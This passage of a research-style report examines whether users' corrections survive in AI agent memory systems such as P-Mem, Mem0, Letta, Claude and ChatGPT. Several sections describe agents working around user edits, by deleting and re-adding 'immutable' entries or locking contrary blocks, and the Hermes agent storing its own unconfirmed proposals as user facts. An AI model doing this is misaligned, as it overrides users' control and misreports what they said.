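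ACCEPT and REJECT distinguish an update from a correction, which an end date does not do clearly. CONTEST would also work well for the joke, because her correction would stay current while the conflict remained unresolved.

All this depends on the model choosing the right operation. If it takes the joke literally and chooses ACCEPT, her correction is no longer the current value. But P-Mem still stores the correction, along with a link to what replaced it. When she objects again, the program can follow that link and restore her statement in its stored wording, without using a model to reconstruct it.

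### Outdated answers in long chat histories

P-Mem's best-known result is a fall in the stale-answer rate from 19.4 to 10.9 per cent. This rate is the share of questions about changed facts that a system answers with the old value. Qin and Lu measured it on LongMemEval's 78 knowledge-update questions, each with a history of about 48 chat sessions. Every system used the same small language model (Qwen3-4B) to answer.

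The two percentages come from different systems. The 19.4 per cent figure is for MemoryOS, a rival system that searches stored sessions. P-Mem itself gave outdated answers 23.6 per cent of the time until the researchers added a step they call pruning, which cut the rate to 10.9 per cent. Of the 55 questions they could score this way, the number with outdated answers fell from 13 to 6.

Pruning happens when the user asks a question, so the result provides little evidence about settling values in advance. P-Mem retrieves twelve old messages and checks pairs that are similar but have different dates. If the model finds that two messages give different values for the same thing, the program drops the earlier one. In the parent's case, her joke could cause the program to drop her correction from the model's input. Pruning also lowered overall accuracy on the 78 questions from 69.2 to 65.4 per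 cent, because it removed some messages that the model still needed. Across all 500 LongMemEval questions, the drop was larger, from 52.6 to 45.6 per cent. Counting the films a user has watched, for example, requires every mention, but the model can treat a new film as a replacement for the last one. This is a reason to keep old entries, since a message that looks outdated for one question may be essential for another.

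Qin and Lu also tested the approach P-Mem was designed for, in which the system decides each value as it reads the chats and answers only from those values. It did worse than searching the old messages. Accuracy was 52.6 per cent, and 33.3 per cent of the scored answers were outdated. Using a larger model to extract facts raised accuracy to 61.5 per cent and cut outdated answers to 20.4 per cent, but the pruned search was still better on both measures.

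The problem had two causes. The small model missed facts mentioned in passing, and the system often failed to match facts about the same thing, spreading 20,141 facts over 18,050 keys. If it filed the parent's error under "health condition" and her correction under "ADHD status", it would keep both as current, as an add-only store does. Merging keys more aggressively cut the outdated answers to 13.0 per cent, but it also combined some facts that belonged apart, and accuracy fell to 57.7 per cent.

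### Facts that change several times

P-Mem did far better where the keys were clear. Qin and Lu adapted ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, so that a target object moved one, two, four or eight times while four other objects also moved. The system then had to say where the target object was. They ran 140 cases for each number of moves.

P-Mem answered every question correctly at every length. When the same model worked from the ten most similar messages instead, its accuracy fell from 100 per cent after one move to 72.9 after two, 42.9 after four and 25.0 after eight. The model nearly always had the messages it needed but could not put them in order. When it was shown the relevant messages in order, it scored at least 94.3 per cent.

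This matters for stores that only add entries, because the model has to work out their order each time it answers. Mem0's entries carry dates, so a fairer comparison is a version of the test that numbered each message by when it arrived. With those numbers, the model scored 64.3 per cent after eight moves, much better than the 25.0 per cent without them but well short of P-Mem.

The test was easy for P-Mem in one respect, because each update was a plain sentence naming the object and its new place. A larger test, with up to 18,332 facts streamed through each system, suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing the order of the facts. On questions about a single fact, a plain list with order labels gave outdated answers about 6 per cent of the time, and P-Mem 4 to 6 per cent. The older Mem0 pipeline ranged from 43.8 to 59.2 per cent, though it ran on a small model and on material unlike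 the conversations it was designed for. P-Mem had a clearer advantage over the labelled list on questions that required combining several facts. On the shortest stream, it answered 41 per cent of those questions correctly with a single search, against 14 per cent for the list.

### Recovering from a wrong change

The experiment closest to the parent's situation tested whether a system could undo a mistake. One message gave an object's location, and a later one falsely reported that the object had been moved. A retraction then withdrew that report without repeating the original location, so the system had to recover the location from its own memory to answer correctly. Qin and Lu counted only the cases in which a system had first accepted the false report.

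| System | Recovered when the retraction came at once | Recovered after 32 unrelated events |
|---|---|---|
| P-Mem | 100% | 100% |
| P-Mem set to discard displaced values | 0% | 0% |
| Search over the original messages | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Graphiti | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the first two rows is nearly guaranteed by design, since no system can restore a value after deleting its only copy. Graphiti's result is more informative because Graphiti still held the original location in every case but had no operation for reopening a fact it had closed. Keeping the parent's correction in the store is therefore not enough if the system cannot make it current again.

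The older Mem0 pipeline accepted the false report in only 12 of the 140 cases, and in 11 of those the original location survived elsewhere in the store. So a system that is allowed to overwrite may do so less often than one would expect from its rules, at least when it uses a small model. Qin and Lu used a version from before the April change, so their results don't describe the current Mem0.

The tests also covered unresolved conflicts, in which two reports gave different locations and a later check showed which was right. P-Mem flagged the conflict every time before the check, and answered 97.9 per cent of questions correctly after it. Search over the original messages flagged the conflict in 96.4 per cent of cases, but was right only 57.1 per cent of the time after the check. Outside these purpose-built tests, the model almost always chose ACCEPT, so there is little evidence on how well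 it would recognise a correction or a joke in an ordinary chat.

### Stores that keep growing

A memory that never loses anything keeps growing for as long as the user keeps talking. Disk space is a minor concern, since the facts and search index for a history of about 48 sessions took up less than 4 megabytes in Qin and Lu's tests. The main difficulty is finding the right entry among many similar ones. Mem0's overall score on BEAM fell from 64.1 per cent at 1 million tokens to 48.6 per cent at 10 million, which the company attributes to similar content appearing many times. In the parent's memory, a search might have to pick out a single correction from among a dozen entries based on the original mistake.

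Mem0's remedies for developers include expiry dates, bulk deletion and an optional feature called memory decay, which multiplies an entry's search score by up to 1.5 if it was used recently and by as little as 0.3 if it has been idle. None of these treats a correction differently from any other entry. Decay could even favour the error, because every entry a search returns counts as used. If "The user has ADHD" comes up each time the parent plans her week, it keeps its high rank, while a correction in different words may drop in the rankings.

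The need to clean up entries has also brought back rewriting. In June 2026, Mem0 listed coding-agent plugins with a background process that merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and removes stale entries. The extraction step still only adds entries, but in these plugins a model again decides which of two conflicting entries to keep.

### When the user wants an entry gone

A parent who deletes an entry about ADHD may want no record of the subject, but a system that only marks the entry as withdrawn would still store its text. Qin and Lu concede that demoting a value does not erase it. They write that to honour a privacy request, a system like theirs would have to delete the value, the numerical representation used to search for it, and anything derived from it.

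When a user permanently deletes an entry, no record of their objection remains, so a later extraction can write the same fact again. This is a problem for the usual reply that the ban on deletion should apply to the agent but not the user. Mem0 already works this way in part, since its delete function removes an entry permanently.

### Whose statement counts

P-Mem preserves the parent's words but gives them no special standing. Qin and Lu note as a limitation that the model choosing the operations does not weigh a source's authority, so an unreliable statement can displace a trusted one. They had malicious text in mind, but an assistant's guess can displace a user's correction for the same reason.

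Zhu and Wu's system labels each item by its source, distinguishing what was typed by hand from what a model inferred. It builds its most trusted store directly from the user's notes and keeps inferred material separate, so a faulty inference cannot alter what the user wrote.

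## The case for making user edits binding

An agent's memory can keep every word a user wrote and still list the agent's guess as the current fact. On a stricter view of agent memory, a user's correction is binding. The agent can read and use the corrected entry but cannot change or remove it without the user's consent, and the program enforces this regardless of the model's output.

### Why the user should have the last word

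Users know more than the model about most of the facts it stores about them. For example, a parent who asks about ADHD knows why she asked, but the assistant has only the text of her question. An adult with ADHD could just as easily have written the same text, so the assistant can't work out her reason by rereading it.

Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, argues for user control on the grounds that an assistant works in a setting shaped by the user's own experience, on which users are "by definition, the primary experts". She calls memory a "governance surface", a part of the technology through which users, companies and policymakers can influence what an AI system does. Ordinary people cannot inspect a model's weights or training data, but they can read a memory such as "The user has ADHD" and see that it is wrong. Joshi expects that users with real control over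 memory would repair their assistants and decide how much risk to accept, which would reduce failures overall. She has no measurements to support this, and she accepts that control over memory also needs other safeguards and outside oversight.

A correction is also a weak control if the model is allowed to override it using its own judgement. The model that misread the parent's question may well be the one that later decides whether to keep her correction, and it can make the same mistake again. A more capable model would misread fewer chats, but the parent still could not tell which of her corrections it would keep. She would have to keep checking the settings page, and would probably give up after finding the same error there a third time.

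Making user edits binding might not restrict the agent much. If users correct memory entries as rarely as they request them, the agent could still revise nearly all of its memory.

While writing her article, Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask her reflective questions one at a time instead of in a list. Versions of "User prefers to be asked diagnostic questions one by one" appeared in its memory, but ChatGPT did not reliably comply. When she asked what it knew about her personal life, the answer did not fully match its list of saved memories, so she could not tell what counted as memory.

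Her experience supports the complaint that users have little control, but it also shows the limits of locking memory entries. ChatGPT had stored her instruction and nothing had overwritten it. A lock would have kept the entries unchanged, but ChatGPT could still have asked its questions in a list.

### What ChatGPT users asked for

When OpenAI moved from a list of saved memories to an automatic summary in 2026, users protested on the company's community forum. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user called Deltarune asked OpenAI to keep saved memories available and editable, and to give them priority over any summary.

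Another user in the thread had used saved memories to configure ChatGPT, with entries telling it, for example, to patch a draft instead of rewriting it. When an entry was wrong, the user could find and fix it. The summary merged the separate entries into ChatGPT's own interpretation of them. The user asked for "a way to pin exact memories so they aren't rewritten, merged, or abstracted away".

A later post explained that a summary could reduce someone's saved details about their supplements, medication and follow-up dates to "the user has insomnia and uses sleep medication". Similar shortening could turn the parent's correction into a remark that she is dealing with ADHD.

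The people in the thread depend heavily on the feature, so their posts show that some users want pinned entries but not how many do. Most want to preserve instructions and working details, and none describes the summary reversing a fact they had corrected.

In a staff reply, Mark G. said that the summary "is not intended to replace Saved Memories", which he described as user-controlled and editable. One user had asked what the word "legacy" meant in OpenAI's release notes, taking it as a possible sign that saved memories would disappear. In a second reply, Mark G. acknowledged the confusion and said he had passed on the feedback. He did not explain the word or respond to the request for pins.

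OpenAI now presents saved memories and the summary as alternatives. Where the option is available, a user selects "Saved memories" in the settings to get the legacy version and "Try improved memory" to return to the new one. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* also reports that turning off the new system brings back the old one. Mark G.'s statement is therefore true in that saved memories still exist, but a user who wants a list of separate entries apparently has to give up the new system. In another thread, *Memory Summary Cannot Replace Saved Memories for Power Users and Business Workspaces*, a user asked OpenAI to document what it preserves, what it summarises and what it no longer guarantees.

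OpenAI comes nearest to offering a pin in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which promises that saved memories "are kept until you delete them". The company recommends them for anything ChatGPT should always remember. Promising to keep an entry is weaker than promising to keep its wording. ChatGPT's *bio* tool can update and delete entries, and OpenAI does not mention a setting that prevents it from changing a particular entry. Some plans offer version history for saved memories, which may let a user find the earlier text.

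### Letta's read-only flag

Letta has write protection, a check in code that stops the agent from changing stored text. Each memory block has a `read_only` field, which is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the program labels the block as read-only in the model's input and rejects any attempt to edit it. The code review *Letta* confirms that the code that runs the memory tools enforces the flag, so the protection works even if the model ignores the label. A read-only block would have prevented the lost update in which a background agent, working from an old copy, erased the parent's correction.

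However, the flag covers a whole block. The `human` block holds everything about the user, so locking it to protect one sentence about ADHD would also stop the agent from recording the parent's new address. Letta suggests the flag for material such as company policies, which an agent needs to read but not edit. A developer could add a small read-only block for corrections and have the settings page write the user's words there. Letta does not describe this arrangement, but its blocks appear to allow it.

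Even then, the agent could write the opposite in any block it can still edit. It may also be able to create new blocks with a tool that a developer shared on Letta's forum under the title *Tool to allow an agent to create a new memory block*. A second tool in the same post takes the read-only setting as an input. An agent with that tool could put "The user has ADHD" in a new block and lock it, because the setting controls who may change a text, regardless of who wrote it.

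In MemFS, Letta's newer system, the agent edits memory with ordinary file tools, so a check inside the memory tools no longer stops it. Letta moved the protection to git. *Git-Backed Memory Repos*, Letta's instructions for the agent, describes a `read_only: true` line in a file's header that only the server or the user may set. A hook, a small program that git runs before accepting a commit, rejects the commit if the agent has modified a file with that line or has added, removed or changed the line itself. Letta says the server would reject these changes anyway, so the hook is a second check.

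The hook runs only when the agent commits, so the agent can alter its local copy before then. Git also lets anyone skip this kind of hook with a single option, so the server's check is stronger. An agent whose memory stays on one machine does not send its commits to Letta's server, so it would have only the hook. The instructions also show how to remove a block by deleting its file, but they don't specify whether the ban on modifying read-only files covers deletion.

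It is unclear how much of this protection still applies. Letta does not mention read-only files in its current description of MemFS, and the sample file there has only a name and a description in its header. Letta still recommends the flag in its guide to memory blocks but marks it as deprecated in its API reference, which usually means developers should stop relying on it. Anyone building on MemFS today would have to test whether the protection works.

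### Mem0's immutable entries

Mem0's protection suits the parent better because it covers a single entry. According to its *Update Memory Operation*, a developer can mark an entry as immutable, and any later attempt to update it fails with an error.

The protection applies to updates but not to deletion. Mem0 tells developers that they must delete an immutable entry and add it again to change it. An agent with tools for both could delete "The user's daughter may have ADHD; the user does not" and add "The user has trouble concentrating", which would have the same result as overwriting the entry. Mem0 does not mention any rule that lets a person delete an immutable entry but stops an agent from doing so. If the model receives the error message along with the advice to delete and re-add, it may follow that advice.

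Mem0 expects agents to manage entries. It offers them the update function as a tool, and its post on managing memory in code describes updating and deleting entries "in response to agent actions."

A developer can close the gap by withholding the delete tool from the agent and allowing deletion only from the settings page. Mem0's extraction step now only adds entries, so neither that step nor the agent could then remove the parent's correction. The agent's mistaken entries would still accumulate alongside the correction.

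### Claude's separate list of edits

Anthropic's earlier memory design for Claude seems to have protected user edits by storing them separately. When the company launched this memory in September 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Claude would "adjust the memories it references" based on what users told it to focus on or ignore.

The most detailed account comes from a user, Marinoni Moretto (2025). *The Complete Guide to Claude's memory_user_edits* explains that Claude received a summary of past chats, which the system wrote automatically, and a numbered list of the user's edits at the start of a conversation. Claude had a tool to view, add, remove and replace edits. The list could hold up to 30 edits of at most 200 characters each.

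Anthropic's help article gives neither limit, so the figures come only from this guide. For the older design, Anthropic says only that users could ask Claude to edit the summary or add instructions to its memory, and that changes made in chat took effect in the next conversation, without waiting for the daily update. According to the guide, the list worked only inside projects (separate workspaces within Claude), a restriction Anthropic does not mention.

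If the guide is right, the daily process rewrote the summary and left the list alone. The parent's edit, "The user does not have ADHD; she was asking about her daughter", would have fitted within 200 characters and kept its wording from one night to the next. Claude still had a tool for changing the list, but it was supposed to use it when the user asked, so a mistake was more likely to happen while she was there to notice it.

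The separate list did not correct the summary, though, so the summary could still say that the parent had ADHD, and Claude would read both texts. Marinoni Moretto describes a similar conflict while working on a tool for LinkedIn users. He had stored an edit, labelled "CRITICAL", saying that 95 per cent of the processing took place on the customer's side. When he asked how to sync a desktop with a phone, Claude still assumed that a central server did the processing. He believes that a mention of servers in his technical documents misled it.

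He nevertheless found the list useful. By his count, the share of replies with mistakes about his product's architecture fell from about 40 to about 15 per cent after a week with five edits. This is weak evidence, because he scored 30 questions about his own project and other things may have changed between the two periods. He also found that edits worked better for facts than for instructions about behaviour, which fits Joshi's trouble with the request for one question at a time. The parent's correction is a fact, so by his account it would have been more likely to work.

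### Claude's topic files

Anthropic announced a different arrangement on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Memory now consists of short files, one for each topic, which both the user and Claude edit. A correction can therefore replace the mistake in the file itself, with no separate summary that still contains the error. However, the user's words are no longer stored separately from Claude's.

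The changeover put old corrections at some risk. Anthropic told users who thought Claude had forgotten something to export their old memory by 9 September, paste it back into a chat and highlight the missing part. It did not say what had happened to the edits users had made under the old design. A parent whose correction was lost had about two weeks from the announcement to notice.

It is also unclear whether users can still write the stored text themselves. Anthropic tells them to open a topic and change it with the edit icon, which sounds like typing over the text. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* describes another step, in which the user types into a prompt bar what Claude should change. If the feature works that way, the parent is asking Claude to correct the file and Claude may choose the wording, so deletion would be the only change she makes entirely herself.

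Anthropic promises that a fix applies to every later conversation, but it does not explain what happens when one of them touches on a topic the user has edited. Claude might keep the user's wording, change it or replace it, and Anthropic does not say whether Claude can tell which sentences the user wrote. The help article mentions no way to lock a topic or return to an earlier version. Anthropic also states that it does not log individual members' edits to memory, so an organisation's administrator could not use the logs to find out who changed a file.

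Some organisations set their own limit on how long Anthropic keeps chats, and the limit can also apply to memory. Anthropic then deletes any memory entry that hasn't been updated within that period. This may suit entries about a finished project, but a correction that remains true needs no updates, so it could be deleted. The chat that caused the mistake would be deleted under the same limit, but a more recent entry based on the mistake would remain.

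### Stale entries

OpenAI mainly criticizes saved memories for going out of date. In an FAQ that Thurrott quotes, the company says the old system "relied on users to manually manage updates" and could hold contradictory entries, such as "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". If a user had locked the marathon entry, the agent could not mark the training as over even after the user gave up running.

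This is a strong objection to locking everything. It is weaker against locking only what users have corrected, because the agent could still revise the entries it wrote itself. Many corrections also stay accurate for longer than a training plan does. The parent's correction will remain true unless she receives a diagnosis, and if she later mentions one, the agent can ask whether to change the entry.

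An assistant that asked about every doubtful remark would soon be tiresome. But if the agent can skip the question whenever it feels sure, the user again depends on its judgement, and it could mistake a joke about her "ADHD brain" for news of a diagnosis. A workable lock on user edits will lead to some unnecessary questions or leave some entries outdated.

### Contradictions elsewhere

Locking a sentence in memory doesn't protect the fact the parent wants to preserve. With Letta's flag, Mem0's immutable entries and Claude's old list, the agent can still write the opposite somewhere else.

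To prevent this, the program would have to compare the meaning of each new entry with the locked ones before saving it. That takes a model, and P-Mem's difficulty in matching facts about the same thing suggests that the model would miss some conflicts. It might also wrongly block an entry, such as one about the daughter's diagnosis, because the parent had denied having ADHD herself. Even so, the check would catch some errors that a lock alone would let through. In doubtful cases, the program could hold the new entry until the user had seen it.

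### Mistakes by users

Users get things wrong too. The parent may mistype a correction, or a relative using her account may change an entry about her. The user is also not always the best source. Joshi's argument is about lived experience, but an airline's email is better evidence of a departure time than a traveller's memory. If the traveller enters the wrong time, a binding edit would keep it in place.

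Since the lock restricts only the agent, the traveller can correct the mistake with another edit. The agent can also tell her, without changing the entry, that the email gives a different time. The error lasts only if she ignores the warning or the agent never gives one.

Version history offers another remedy. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes Memory Bank, a memory service for developers that saves a revision each time a memory is created or modified. Nobody can alter a saved revision, and developers can return a memory to an earlier one to undo a bad edit by a user or an agent. As with Letta's git history, though, somebody has to notice the bad write first, so version history is more useful alongside a lock than in place of one.

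Binding edits also make it more important to establish what counts as a user's edit. The program can trace a correction typed on a settings page to the parent's account, but the agent itself writes corrections made in conversation to memory. If the agent could label its own writes as user edits, a joke it misread or a line from a web page she pasted into the chat would receive the same protection as her own words.

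## Do corrections survive repeated rewriting?

The case for a lock on user edits depends partly on how often agents lose corrections without one. A background process may rewrite the parent's entry every night ("The user's daughter may have ADHD; the user does not"), and each rewrite could drop it or change its meaning. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but apparently nobody has followed a user's correction through a long series of rewrites.

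### How small losses add up

Suppose that each consolidation pass keeps a correction with probability 0.98, independently of the other passes. A correction then survives *n* passes with probability 0.98ⁿ, so about 36 per cent of corrections remain after 50 passes.

| Passes | Corrections left if each pass keeps 98% | Corrections left if each pass keeps 99.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 90% |
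| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 365 | less than 0.1% | 48% |

If an agent rewrites its memory every night and loses 2 per cent of user corrections per pass, almost every correction is gone after a year. At 0.2 per cent per pass, about half are gone. Both rates are illustrative, since nobody has published a measured one. Testing a single pass would make it hard to tell them apart, because a researcher would have to check about 500 corrections at each rate.

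Real passes are unlikely to be independent, so survival could be better or worse than in the table. It will be better if some corrections are easier to keep than others. Suppose the model always keeps half of them, because they are short and plain, and keeps each of the rest 96 per cent of the time. It still keeps an average of 98 per cent on the first pass, but 56 per cent survive 50 passes, because all the losses come from the second half and slow down as fewer of those corrections remain. A lost correction can also return if the model rereads the chat in which the user made it.

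Corrections will survive less often if the risk of losing them grows with each rewrite. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces one fact, a user's favourite skincare brand, through a summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after each session. The brand was at word 136 of 340 after session 8 and at word 1,164 of 1,255 by session 30. Over the next five sessions, every rewrite exceeded its word limit, and the brand was lost when the program cut the excess from the end. A correction near the end of a long summary could be lost in the same way, even if the model understood it.

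### Lessons that got worse with every update

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps rewriting its own memory. Their agents stored lessons about how to do tasks. The clearest experiment used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 of the chosen puzzles without any memory.

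The researchers then had it turn the puzzles into written lessons, one puzzle at a time, and gave it the correct solution at every step so that bad input could not explain a bad memory. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53 per cent of the same puzzles. When it instead drew its lessons from all the puzzles in a single update, it still solved every one. (The paper's abstract states that the model failed on 54 per cent of the puzzles, but the body gives 54 per cent as its accuracy.)

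The decline also appeared in a larger test of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least once in ten attempts without memory. Its average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5 per cent without memory and 38.5 per cent after ten rounds of consolidation.

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the same puzzles in the same order and changed only the information and actions available to it at each update. The scores are for GPT-5.4 after 400 steps.

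| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why errors compound. First, the model loses some information when it initially condenses a record. Second, its early lessons stay in its context and bias later ones, so a small mistake influences the next update. Third, editing lessons in place gradually degrades them.

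The paper calls in-place rewriting the most damaging of the three, but the table doesn't clearly support that ranking. Letting the model add lessons but not rewrite them raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. Much of the harm seems to have come simply from the model seeing the old lessons. The case for a store that only adds entries is also weaker, because allowing deletion raised accuracy from 50 to 64 per cent.

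*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) supports the point about bias from earlier text. In its experiments, agents passed on what they had learned in short notes, and a chain of eight agents ended up about where a single agent stood after four turns. Most of the loss arose because each agent based its note on the previous one. When an agent could also read the full record, its note recovered most of the lost information.

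Access to the record can help or hurt the parent. The records in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were correct solutions, so going back to them could only help. Hers include the question about symptoms that first misled the assistant, as well as the message correcting it.

### How much of this applies to a user's correction

Zhang and colleagues also tested seven published memory frameworks, including Mem0 and Letta. Each finished below its own peak in at least one setting, but this is weak evidence of decline because the highest of several noisy scores will usually be above the last one. A fall below the score without memory is stronger evidence, and this happened with two more capable models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in a coding agent with full control of its memory, solved 28 per cent of test puzzles without memory, 40 per cent at its peak and 18 per cent after 400 steps. The corresponding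 scores for GPT-5.5 were 78, 80 and 68 per cent.

All these scores measure how useful a memory was for solving tasks, not whether a particular sentence survived. Writing a lesson also requires the model to generalise from several cases, and it made many of its mistakes at that step. The parent's correction only needs copying, so it is probably more likely to survive than the puzzle results suggest.

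One kind of mistake that Zhang and colleagues found is relevant here. The model tended to strip out the conditions under which a lesson applied, so advice for one kind of task interfered with another. The parent's correction is such a condition, since it specifies which family member the ADHD question concerns. If a rewrite drops that detail, the original error returns.

Evidence on facts about users is more favourable to rewriting. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested whether an agent with a text memory acted on 12 facts about its user. In tasks similar to the earlier ones, it acted on 64 per cent of them with ordinary rewriting and 8 per cent without. On questions that drew on several sessions, it scored 71 per cent with rewriting and zero without. The experiment used only three user histories, and the results varied widely between them, but the gap is too large to dismiss. An agent that never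 rewrote its memory might keep a correction intact but rarely use it.

### A claim that became correct and then wrong again

In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed individual claims from one rewrite to the next, which is closer to what a test of corrections would need. Their agent worked in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, and kept a short summary of what had happened. At each step, a small language model (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) wrote a new summary from the old one, the agent's last action and the latest observation. The researchers compared the claims in each summary with the true state of the simulation and labelled them consistent, contradicted, ambiguous or omitted.

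In one episode, the model wrote in its summary that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed the agent in the kitchen and the pot empty. The model corrected the location in its new summary but kept the claim about the pot. A later summary got the location wrong again, although the agent had not left the kitchen. The error about the pot lasted through several updates despite repeated observations of an empty pot. It then became vague and finally disappeared, but no summary ever recorded that the pot was empty.

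The location claim shows that restoration can occur, but Choi and colleagues do not report how often it does. They analysed only this episode, which they chose after looking at the results, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate.

This model was limited to 150 tokens per summary, and a larger model with more room might have avoided the mistake. But the agent's task was in one way easier than remembering the parent's correction, because the agent kept receiving evidence of the true state from the simulation, while the parent may state her correction only once.

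*KEEPER* also illustrates a problem with judging memory by task scores. Choi and colleagues trained the model in several ways, and the best method raised its score on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. They caution that a higher score does not show that fewer errors persisted. They also point out that a model can shed old errors by discarding more of its history, which can also lose correct facts. For the parent, a model that relied less on its previous summary would carry fewer mistakes forward, but it might forget her correction just as readily.

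### What a single write does to the wording

A rewrite can weaken a statement without making it false. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) measures one such change with LAPSE, a benchmark of paired statements. In one pair, a user says either "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may be temporary, or "I work at Corvida". A model then writes a memory note about the user.

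The main test used DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.2. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" in one note and kept "works" unchanged in the matching note. In no pair did it change only "works" to "is working". The loss went in the same direction in all 11 models the researchers tried.

Released memory systems also lost the distinction. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the writer, Mem0 dropped it from 49 of 128 statements, Graphiti from 47 of the 95 it stored, and Letta from 62 of 90, often by writing a label such as "Works at:". Mem0 did much better with Gemini 3 Flash, dropping it from only 15 of 128. The distinction also survived more often in real statements from users than in invented ones. When only the verb showed that something was temporary, each of the three main models lost the distinction in 5 to 9 of fewer than 30 cases.

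Adding an instruction to preserve the user's tense solved the problem for GPT-5.6 Luna but made GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-2-32B worse, so a prompt instruction is not a dependable safeguard.

Panthi and colleagues then tested whether the lost wording affected later behaviour. A second model received a dated note and a request from the user. It could either complete the request using the remembered fact or first ask the user to confirm it.

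| Model reading the note | Acted without asking when the note had "works" | Acted without asking when the note had "is working" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 64% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58% | 66% |

The wording of a note can change what an assistant does, but the direction depends on the assistant. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were more careful when the note suggested a temporary situation, while Kimi K2.6 was less careful. The difference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was too small to be statistically reliable. The verb made no difference for three other models, which either always asked when the note was at least a month old or never asked. The notes' ages differed between models, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

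LAPSE tests one write and contains no corrections, but it is relevant to the parent because her entry includes the word "may". If a model changes "The user's daughter may have ADHD" to "The user's daughter has ADHD", it has invented a diagnosis. Tense and doubt are different, but other work suggests that models lose both. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through repeated extraction and consolidation, and found that changes in timing and certainty became substantially more common over the rounds. In one example, a woman's plan to set up an academy became a statement that she was already building it.

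Panthi and colleagues' results also provide some evidence about independence. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed all 16 statements about where a user was staying, while GPT-5.6 Luna changed none of them. Some wordings may be almost certain to fail with one model and almost certain to survive with another. In that case, most of the damage would occur in the first few passes, and the 36 per cent figure would poorly predict whether any particular correction survives.

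### Tests that include a correction

Some studies come closer to the parent's situation because they give the agent newer information that contradicts its memory. The agent can record the change correctly on the first write. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon describes a session in which a colleague named Alice becomes an administrator and loses the role the same day. Mem0 and LangMem, a set of open-source memory tools, both recorded that the promotion had been reversed. When the session did not mention the reversal, both stored the promotion as a plain fact.

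Agents handle corrections less well when the earlier version is already in memory. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the stored files of Hermes, an open-source personal agent, after it had processed a series of conversations. Hermes still held the outdated value in 27 to 47 per cent of the cases in which the user and the agent had revised something. It also stored proposals of its own that the user had never acknowledged, and it recorded 86 to 100 per cent of these stored proposals as confirmed information or facts about the user.

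In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent corrects its notes when a user asks. The user first makes a dubious claim in a chat, for example that throwing away belongings is never right, and the agent may save it. The user then asks the agent, over two turns, to correct or delete the note. About 75 per cent of the saved claims were still there afterwards, and the figures were nearly identical in the two agent frameworks tested, both running MiniMax-M3.

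The requests helped more than one would expect from the share of notes removed. In a new chat, the share of answers that relied on the claim fell from 35.3 to 29.9 per cent in one framework and from 36.5 to 30.9 per cent in the other, roughly the level in chats where the agent had saved nothing. By a rough calculation from the paper's other figures, removing a quarter of the notes would have lowered these rates by only about one point. The agent had probably reworded many of the notes it kept so that they gave the claim less emphasis.

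Corrections also worked better when users asked the agent to change its notes. In one framework, failures on questions in the same subject area fell from 36.3 to 30.3 per cent when users did this, but only to 33.6 per cent when they took the claim back in conversation without mentioning the notes. The parent would do better to say "Please correct what you have saved about me" than "I don't have ADHD", though the gap is modest and comes from one model.

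Corrections also work less well when an agent has repeatedly rewritten the error. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted an old answer in four memory systems, including Mem0 and LangMem, and later added a verified correction. When the system had stored the old answer only once, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly after the correction. When the system had retrieved the old answer six times and written a new version back each time, accuracy was between 64 and 68 per cent.

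Those extra entries all came from one source, but they took up places in the search results, leaving less room for the correction. Thirty more searches did not reduce their share. A parent who corrects the ADHD entry on the first day may therefore have much less to undo than one who notices the error after six weekly plans.

None of these experiments ran for long after the correction. Mao and colleagues tested only one later chat. Li and colleagues stopped all writing to memory once they had added the correction, which came from the benchmark's answer key, not a user. P-Mem's retraction tests checked whether the system could recover an old value, but not whether that value survived later rewriting.

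Two deletion benchmarks may come closest to testing whether corrections survive repeated rewriting. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), After-DeleteBench measures whether a deleted fact returns to memory and whether the agent recalls it in a later session, and Bemula measures relearning after a user asks the agent to forget something. Both start from a request to remove information, according to the survey. The parent's correction replaces a false statement with a true one, and the true statement has to survive too.

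### Errors and deliberate restoration

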